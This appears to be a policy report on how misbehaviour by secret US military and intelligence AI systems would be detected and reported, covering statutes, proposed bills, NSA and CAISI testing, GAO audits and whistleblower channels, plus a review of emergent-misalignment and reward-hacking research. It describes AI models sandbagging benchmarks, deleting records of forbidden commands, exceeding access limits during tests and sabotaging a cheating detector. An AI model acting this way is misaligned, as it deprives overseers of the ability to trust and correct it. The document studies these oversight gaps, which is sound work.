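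The directive is mainly about reliability and human responsibility. Its reviewers might discover a misaligned weapon if it attacked the wrong targets in a test, but approval does not require anyone to look for hidden aims. The directive also exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the intrusion model. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy therefore leaves out much of the offensive AI that agencies are now adopting. Trump's memorandum also required an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, which was meant to revise these terms.

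Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more on how it applies the directive. Under the 2024 defence act, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Under the 2025 act, it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

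That makes section 1061 unusual among these rules, because a committee could publish the notice without revealing a secret. But officials send the notice to report that they have skipped a review, and nobody has to send another if the weapon then malfunctions. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon need not tell the committees if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

### The defence act for 2026

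Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year and often uses it to set rules for the Pentagon. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the act for the 2026 fiscal year became law on 18 December 2025. Three of the act's sections matter most for secret AI.

Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to design a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. Misalignment is not listed, although the principle of governability would give the team a reason to include it. The team must finish the framework by June 2027, and the department must assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028. Officials must brief the defence committees within 30 days of the team's important milestones, but an incident does not trigger a briefing.

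A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation don't count. The intrusion model has about 60 users and may never have left testing, so the first rule excludes it and the second probably does too. Basumallik and colleagues argue that these exclusions may cover the Pentagon's own most advanced AI work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. The threshold makes sense for office software, where more users usually mean more harm from a fault, but much less sense for a hacking tool, which a handful of people can use to attack a whole country's networks.

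Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, who must write a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach AGI. Their strategy must include guardrails to keep humans making the decisions and to prevent misuse. Misalignment would fit naturally under "risk mitigation", but the committee can choose how much attention to give it. The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the 1 April deadline, and it had no duty to announce this. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked Hegseth for a briefing.

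ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* gives the full text of Section 6603, which applies to the intelligence agencies. The section extends their AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that run in classified environments. It also requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, covering qualities including safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. A tester could reasonably treat misalignment as a matter of safety or trustworthiness. But Congress's example use cases are machine translation and recognising objects in images, which are very different from an agent that moves through a network by itself.

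The section does not require anyone to report a failed test, inside government or out. It also applies only within the intelligence community, which includes the NSA but not Cyber Command, even though the same general leads both. The standards could therefore cover a model when the NSA uses it but not when Cyber Command does.

### Bills that would require reports

In October 2026 Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its terms. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous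 actions". They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report a national security incident such as stolen weights within 72 hours and a worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material.

This bill is mostly about spies, but it would cover misalignment much more directly than anything in the 2026 act. In the Fox television interview *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks stressed the danger from Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reports would go to the Pentagon, which is also the customer. The $100 million threshold could exempt a small contractor that specialises in tuning other companies' models for hacking, and the least-tested models may come from such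 contractors.

Gillibrand's own earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would go further. Introduced in June, it would require contractors to report "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action", among other things, if they pose a significant risk and the Pentagon does not already know of them. It covers any company that supplies a frontier model to the department, whatever the contract's value. The company would have seven days to report, or 72 hours if a model tried to steal its own weights or break into a system that held them. The report would go to an under secretary and then to several other offices, including the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command.

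The bill would also make the Pentagon notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days of receiving a company's report or discovering an incident itself. The duty to report incidents the Pentagon discovers matters most for secret work, because the company may never see the logs. A senior official would also have to approve AI for cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, after realistic testing and with logs that investigators could use later. The committees would normally be notified 15 days before the first deployment. A controlled exercise does not count as deployment, so the approval rule would not apply to the intrusion model yet, but the incident rule would.

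The defence act for 2027 has so far changed nothing. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing that version with a Senate committee's (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A November summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*, still cites the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests it had not yet become law.

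A draft subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The programme covers development and testing as well as operations, so an incident during an exercise would probably count. The draft would also broaden the policy on autonomous weapons to include AI that recommends or influences decisions about using force. Its framework for deploying new models rapidly could leave less time to investigate incidents.

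Representative Ronny Jackson's narrower proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats and give Congress an unclassified report by July 2028. It covers spies and careless employees but does not mention how the models themselves behave. Banks and Gillibrand's bill could easily be narrowed to something similar in negotiations, since the part Banks has promoted is the one about insiders.

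### Who would hear about the login

The table traces the login on the supply server through each of these channels, assuming that only the engineer in the unit has noticed it.

| Rule | Does it cover misalignment? | Who must hear of the login, and when | Would anyone outside the executive branch learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only through serious incidents | Nobody | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | No | Nobody | No |
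| California's SB 53 | Yes, if a model deceives its developer | Nobody | No |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Depends on how each defines an incident | Nobody, if the developer doesn't know | No |
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Cancelled | Nobody | No |
| 2026 White House memorandum | Partly, through steerability | No duty or deadline in the public text | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mainly reliability and human judgment | Nobody, because it exempts cyber | No |
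| Section 1533 | Not named | Nobody, because the system has too few users | No |
| Section 1535 | If the committee chooses | Nobody | Only if the committee's report mentions it |
| Section 6603 | Possibly, as safety or trustworthiness | Nobody | No |
| October 2026 Senate bill | Yes | The Pentagon, within seven days, but only if the company finds out | Unlikely |
| June 2026 Senate bill | Yes | The armed services committees, within seven days of the Pentagon's discovery | Yes, in Congress |
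| House incident programme | Not named | The Pentagon's own programme | Unclear |

Under the published rules now in force, the engineer would tell a superior, and the base's network defenders would probably hear about it too, because someone had used a real password without permission. The defenders might well record a security breach, change the password and close the case without anyone asking why the model had accessed the server.

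Congress's other ways of hearing about secret operations suit this incident badly. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but that rule doesn't cover a stray login to its own server. If the NSA had run the exercise, it would have had to keep the intelligence committees informed of any significant intelligence failure, but the agency itself would have been the first to judge whether four minutes on a supply server was significant. If the model belonged to a special access programme, even fewer members and staff could be told.

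Gillibrand's June bill is the only proposal here that would clearly require the incident to be reported outside the executive branch. If the seven-day deadline ran from the engineer's discovery, the committees would hear within nine days of the login. They could question officials in private, but the bill protects classified information, so the public would learn of the incident only if the Pentagon declassified the report or someone leaked it.

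Even then, much would depend on what the engineer recorded as the cause of the login. The bill covers "materially concerning" behaviour, and the Pentagon would issue guidance on what counts as material. An engineer who concluded that the model had deliberately ignored its limits would probably have to report it, but one who blamed a poorly isolated practice range could reasonably decide that there was nothing to report. In that case, the seven-day reporting period would never begin.

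## How well the US government's own checks work

Under the published rules, most news of a misbehaving secret model stays inside the executive branch, so much depends on how well that branch checks AI itself. Officials test companies' models before release and are also supposed to test the AI their own agencies use. Readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these jobs for evidence about the other. In 2026 the government took a much closer interest in companies' models, often in secret, while the offices responsible for checking the military's own AI were short of staff.

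### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a group of agencies 60 days to set up a testing system for new models. A company with a powerful model in development would go through it roughly like this:

1. The agencies put the model through a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how good it is at hacking.
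2. The director of the NSA compares the result with a threshold and, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.
3. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. They might be banks or power companies that need time to fix their software.
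5. The company releases the model when it likes, because the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

The threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and a developer may never learn how its model scored.

Companies can refuse to hand over a model, but they have no say in the designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, makes this point in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. However, the NSA would probably need the company's help to test an unreleased model, so a company that refused might avoid the designation until release.

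An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter 30-day period because companies could comply without delaying a release. Thirty days is probably enough to run a set of hacking tests, but it is a short time to look for a hidden aim. Testers might have to study how the company trained the model and design new experiments if the first results were ambiguous.

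However, the order does not require anyone to look for a hidden aim. It requires testers to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention alignment. Suppose the threshold for designation is 60 points out of 100. One model scores 80 and stays within every limit the testers set. Another scores 40, but during the test it runs a forbidden command and deletes the record of it. The NSA would designate only the first model. Testers who noticed the deleted record could tell the company, and nothing in the order stops them from searching for such behaviour.

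A hacking score is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, because a model that hacks badly can do less damage whatever it is trying to do. But the published steps don't include that closer examination. They go from the score to early access and then to helping defenders patch their systems. A misaligned model might also recognise the benchmark and fail on purpose. Keeping the benchmark secret helps a little, because a company can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

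CAISI's testing is broader than the order's, but it has a similar limit. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and renegotiated them in 2026 to fit the administration's priorities. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These areas all concern what a person might do with a model's help, and the list does not include misalignment, where the model itself is the problem.

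The order's testing steps also cover only the models that developers bring to the government. If the NSA then adapts one of these models to attack foreign networks, those steps do not require anyone to test the adapted version.

### CAISI's public reports

News of the pause in CAISI's public reports came out a week after Trump signed the order. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

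Senator Budd objected partly out of concern for outside evaluation. In his letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he noted that the leading companies regularly work with independent testing groups, and argued that publishing government findings helps those groups and future researchers. If he is right, the pause deprived the public of CAISI's results and also made everyone else's testing slightly worse.

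The silence ended on 23 July, when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was released by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A chart in the study shows how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. So officials were willing to publish at least some hacking results, seven weeks after Trump ordered a classified benchmark for the same skill.

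CAISI has also reported on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to NIST's news page. Budd had asked for reports like these. But Z.ai released the weights of both models, so anyone with enough computing power could have tested them. Outsiders have a greater need for the government's findings on unreleased American models, which they can't test. It is unclear whether officials lifted the pause or only made exceptions for Chinese models.

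The same page lists guidance for developers on preparing for incidents while they train and evaluate their most advanced systems. This is more relevant to misalignment than a hacking score is, because such incidents include a model escaping its limits during a test. However, the guidance does not show that CAISI itself tests for such behaviour.

Chris Fall, appointed to lead the centre in April, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST now calls the centre CAISSI on its news page. In June the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies made it harder to trust the government's capacity to oversee AI risks.

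### The framework that the White House kept

The order classifies the benchmark, but not the voluntary framework that sets out how companies take part. Officials finished the framework at the end of July and went over it with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies outside the process, researchers, most policymakers and American allies would not see the framework.

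Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, a colleague of Koopman's at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right, because Hickok's reason for hiding the benchmark does not apply to how the program works. A rival would gain very little from learning that companies have to hand over a model by a certain date, or that a particular office writes the report.

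In September, a coalition asked for the framework's public release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally wants more regulation, and the R Street Institute, which generally wants less. Smaller AI companies objected for commercial reasons. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

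A Semafor columnist was less worried. He agreed that secret safety tests do not inspire confidence, but suspected that the government did not yet have an elaborate system to hide. He compared the situation to the early days of aviation.

The best evidence on this comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group. It sued on 1 September, after requesting the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's side. Allen agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The published order doesn't give the executive branch that power, so in September his objection looked exaggerated.

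The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told the group that it was withholding everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index that describes each record without revealing the contents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

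- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government lists as its record on the legal authority for the programme.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages of them, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

Those messages run from 25 June to 17 September. They suggest that the government had designated at least one model, and was approving partners for it, five weeks before it finished the framework. Semafor's columnist was therefore probably wrong to say there was nothing to hide, though a working system for approving partners doesn't mean the government tests models well.

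The government says it is withholding the framework mainly because its release could gravely damage national security. The exemption it cites applies only to classified records, so officials must have decided to classify something that the order had left unclassified. They may have had a good reason, such as that the seven pages describe how the NSA tests models. But the pages might also contain nothing more sensitive than deadlines and confidentiality rules. They might even require tests for misalignment, in which case federal testing is better than the published order suggests.

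### Evidence that the secret checks have force

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If this reporting is right, Allen's complaint in September was more accurate than the text of the order suggested.

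The only case VandeHei describes in detail is about encryption, which protects online banking and private messages. Over several months, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed.

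The NSA then publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected, and gave specific guidance. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

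The NSA disputes part of this. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote on 8 December that the agency was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. The two accounts may be compatible, since VandeHei writes that the discoveries alarmed the NSA but that "the Trump administration" made the request, which could have come from another office. However, his headline does blame the NSA, and a secretive agency has reason to deny such a story whether or not it is true.

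If VandeHei is broadly right, his report is the strongest public evidence for keeping checks inside government. In his account, the companies brought a dangerous discovery to officials who could understand it, and the officials acted before the public heard anything. A wide outside review might have spread the mathematics to the people officials were worried about. The episode also suggests that a voluntary scheme can change what companies do. A company that depends on the government for contracts, security help and goodwill may find a request hard to refuse.

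VandeHei does not explain what "rejected" means. The government could have refused to use a model or asked a company not to release one. He does not name the models, say how many there were, or identify his sources for the claim. He also approves of what he describes, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". It is also unclear what power officials used. The order does not authorise them to block a release, and the only record the government lists on its legal authority is the draft it refused to hand over.

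It is also unknown whether any of these decisions involved misalignment. The encryption case was about a dangerous capability and the risk of theft. If the NSA had stopped a model because it deceived its testers, that would be good evidence that internal checks can catch a misaligned system. But the report is little evidence of whether the NSA looks for misalignment if every model was stopped for being too good at hacking. Publishing the number of models stopped for each general reason would settle this without naming a company or describing a technique.

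Above all, VandeHei's report is about companies' models. The NSA is one of the world's leading code-breaking agencies and has more use than almost anyone for a model that can break encryption. It could have good reasons to want companies to stop such research while it continued its own. The report doesn't indicate whether the NSA did continue, or who would test any resulting model.

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the best models (attack them to find their faults). This weakens the argument that officials don't understand AI well enough to check it, but it also means that few people elsewhere in government could check the NSA's work.

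Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force". VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. In principle, Clayton could coordinate tests of companies' models and ask the NSA how it tests the ones it has adapted. But he heads the agencies that want to use those models, and he does not command military units outside the intelligence community, such as Cyber Command. The Axios report does not describe the task force's members or powers, or whether it will look for misalignment.

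### The Pentagon's office for responsible AI

Much more is known about the checks on the military's own AI, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) spent two years auditing them for Congress. The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, officials say the Responsible AI Division's job is to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while also "streamlining" policy barriers. These aims can conflict, because finding a serious fault in a model builds trust in the testing but does not speed up the model's adoption.

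A 2023 memo gave the division 10 posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio reported that it had filled three by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The reorganisation has also moved the division lower in the department's hierarchy. Its parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also reviews the progress of the department's fastest AI projects every month.

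The council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that period. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

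GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department, including Cyber Command, about one use of AI each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the results. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Four had not identified any operational risks, which might mean the systems were harmless or that nobody had looked for risks.

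The Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. If the same is true elsewhere in the department, staff can use the official tools on an unclassified travel assistant but not on a classified hacking agent. The Air Force complained that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A military tester may therefore be unable to examine how a model was trained, even when everyone involved has a clearance.

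GAO warns that its sample of 10 cases can't represent a department that had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials think the real number is higher. The sample also left out the NSA. GAO did the survey in the summer of 2025, almost a year before the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on its most secret networks. Oversight may have improved since then, or the same small staff may now have far more to check.

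The Pentagon did not contest GAO's findings and agreed by email to both recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. Agreement does not always lead to action, though. In an earlier audit, GAO asked the department for a timetable for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, but in September 2025 GAO was still waiting for an update.

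### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon has another group of internal testers, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with a better claim to independence. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers doubted that the armed services would evaluate their own weapons honestly. The office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

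In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half and allowed seven days for the change, according to Kane and Chaudhry. He argued that the office was doing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry add that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models, which companies update every few months. A test of a language model may therefore be out of date within months, whereas the old approach was to test a weapon thoroughly and then use it for decades.

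One paper concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale the department needs. The department often relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. The White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for reliable and controllable AI, but does not make any office responsible for ensuring this or fund the work. In practice, the office for responsible AI has taken on the job. It began to build clearer testing procedures in the spring, then lost staff because of a buyout programme and an order to return to in-person work.

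Congress's defence act for 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a body to make someone accountable for overseeing AI. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none of them.

Kane and Chaudhry's main example is Maven. In a 2024 army evaluation, the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The military later used Maven, with Claude, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Maven may have become far more accurate by then, but there are no newer public figures. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of its identifications in that campaign were right.

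This is evidence of poor checks on accuracy, and a system can misidentify a truck without being misaligned. But accuracy is easier to test than alignment. An evaluator can show a model 1,000 pictures and count the mistakes, whereas a test for misalignment has to allow for a model that behaves well because it is being tested. An organisation that doesn't know how often its main targeting system is wrong probably doesn't have a good idea of how that system would behave in untested situations.

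Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were overdue for removal, and that good testing speeds up adoption because commanders refuse tools they don't trust. They would also relax one kind of review. Before software can run on a government network, officials decide whether it would make the network less secure, which can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry would give fast-changing models provisional approval and then monitor them. A model can pass this security review and still be useless or dangerous, and they would not relax capability evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its seller claims and how it fails.

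GAO, which does not campaign on AI, found the same shortage of staff as Chaudhry. That agreement matters because Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and he might have gone looking for weaknesses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*.

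Their conclusion seems to conflict with VandeHei's praise for the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Both can be right if the department's best testers work on companies' unreleased models and the department's own networks, while the people responsible for systems like Maven have to rely on the remaining testers. The NSA may also test its own offensive tools very well, which would be good for safety, but the developer would still be checking its own work.

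### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can get into classified programmes, and they look at AI. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…* (2025), published with redactions, reviews how the department's AI office manages its work. It made two recommendations, and the inspector general closed one after verifying that the office had carried it out. A journalist or university researcher can't do that kind of follow-up on a secret programme.

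The review covers governance and purchasing, however, and an office with excellent procedures can still buy a misaligned model. To find the misalignment, an inspector general would need staff who can run experiments on the model, or permission to borrow them. Staff borrowed from the NSA could help test an army system, but they would have a conflict of interest when testing one of the NSA's own.

The office's independence is also limited. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. The dismissals may make inspectors hesitate to tell the administration that a project it favours is unsafe.

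### Congress

GAO's audit shows that Congress can get information from the military when it persists. A Senate committee asked for the review in 2024, and military organisations answered questions from the auditors that they would have ignored from a member of the public. Without those answers, outsiders would not know that seven of the 10 posts were empty. They have little other information because, as GAO notes, the Defense Department is exempt from the rule that requires other agencies to list their uses of AI.

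But the audit took about two years, from September 2024 to October 2026, and a company can release several generations of models in that time. An audit at that pace can still find that an office is understaffed, but it is far too slow to catch a current model that has started to disobey.

Committees can move faster by summoning officials to a private hearing. But they have to know what to ask, and the White House has not been open even about its work with companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc" in August 2026. If VandeHei is right, officials were already talking privately to the companies about encryption by then. The intelligence committees may have known about these talks, but there is no public sign that they did.

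Nolan reports that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. No agency has publicly disclosed anything similar. Agencies may have been luckier or more careful, or they may have had similar accidents and classified them. Congress could find out by asking each agency how many times in the past year a model acted outside its permitted limits, and who determined the cause.

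### Whistleblowers

Intelligence agency employees and contractors who think their agency is ignoring a dangerous fault can legally bypass their superiors and take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem in an intelligence operation that involves classified information, so it could include a hacking model that exceeds its limits. A difference of opinion about policy does not count, and an agency might argue that a dispute over how much to test a model is a policy difference.

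The best-known use of this channel shows that it can work well but that officials can easily obstruct it. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it about three weeks late, after the inspector general had told the committees it existed.

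That complaint was about a conversation, which any member of Congress could read and judge. A complaint about misalignment might consist of 40 pages of logs and an engineer's suspicion that a model had detected that it was being tested. The inspector general would have two weeks to decide whether the complaint was credible, and would probably have to consult experts in the same agency, some of whom might have approved the model.

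The engineer would also be taking a personal risk. People who work on secret programmes need a security clearance to keep their jobs. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful complaint, but courts rarely question an agency's decision about who gets one. An engineer who is certain that a model is dangerous might accept that risk, but one who has seen a single odd login, and thinks there is perhaps a one in five chance that it is a sign of a problem, has much less reason to.

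## Whether offensive work makes misalignment likelier or harder to see

An engineer who sees a hacking model make one odd login has to guess whether it signals something worse. Reporting rules don't help with that guess, because the answer depends on how AI models behave. Researchers have run many relevant experiments since 2025, but nearly all used commercial or open models on civilian tasks, so applying the results to a secret military system takes some inference.

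### Why military work may be a hard case

CNAS suggests that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. One reason is that wars produce situations unlike anything in a model's training. The agent in the coin game looked fine until someone moved the coin, and in a war the enemy has every reason to create unfamiliar situations. Such situations make a hidden fault more likely to surface, though they don't create the fault.

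Offensive work could itself make a model misaligned. AI companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model may have to withhold information from users without a clearance, deceive an adversary and help to use force, but it must not turn that behaviour on its own side. For example, it may lie to a foreign network administrator, but not to the officer who asks what it told the administrator. "Never deceive anyone" is an easier rule to test than "deceive only with authorisation", because testers can count every lie as a failure. AI companies have begun to write specifications that rank whose instructions a model should follow, which should help, but CNAS still considers this kind of alignment meaningfully harder.

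CNAS's most speculative reason is that a model in a military setting might imitate the familiar plot in which military AI turns on its operators. There is some evidence that stories about rogue AI in the training data, such as those about HAL 9000, contribute to misaligned behaviour.

These are arguments rather than measurements. The closest measurements come from experiments where researchers trained a model to do one bad thing and then checked whether it also did others.

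### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (early 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by training it further on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant's code contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and the assistant gave no warning. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers to the main set of questions were misaligned, compared with practically none of the original model's. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

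Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on secure coding. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment. The researchers suspected that the apparent intention mattered more than the code. A model that learns to slip flaws into a trusting customer's software is learning to act like a saboteur and may pick up the rest of that character, whereas writing flawed examples for a teacher is just being helpful.

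*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation, from Wang and colleagues, for why a model would learn such a broad lesson from such narrow examples. They found that different kinds of bad data push models towards a similar internal pattern of general misalignment, and they argue that training reaches this broad pattern more easily than a narrow one that applies only to code.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models not made by OpenAI. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%.

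### Cheating that spreads to sabotage

Betley and colleagues chose bad data on purpose, but in November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a fault that can arise in ordinary training. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Sometimes the model gets the reward without doing the task, as the robotic arm did when it only appeared to grasp objects, and researchers call this reward hacking. In coding, a model might make its program quit early with a signal that the testing software records as a pass.

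Anthropic taught its model about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where they worked. Once the model was cheating regularly, it became more likely to deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time. Standard safety training only partly fixed this. According to CNAS, the model then looked aligned on prompts like those in the safety training but remained misaligned on other tasks.

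Telling the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but much less of the bad behaviour spread. CNAS explains that the model had not learned to see cheating as a transgression, so it didn't learn to transgress in general.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those whose prompts had presented cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that never cheated. The researchers also tried to teach a model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on documents written for the purpose. The model accepted the idea and defended it in debate, but the misalignment still spread. An agency that trained a model on manuals explaining that its operations are lawful might therefore get a model that agrees with the manuals and becomes misaligned anyway.

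Hacking suits reinforcement learning because software can automatically check whether the model got in. But such a check doesn't show how the model did it. A model rewarded for getting around rules may also get around the rules of the exercise, and an automatic scorer could reward that too.

### Whether authorisation makes offensive training safe

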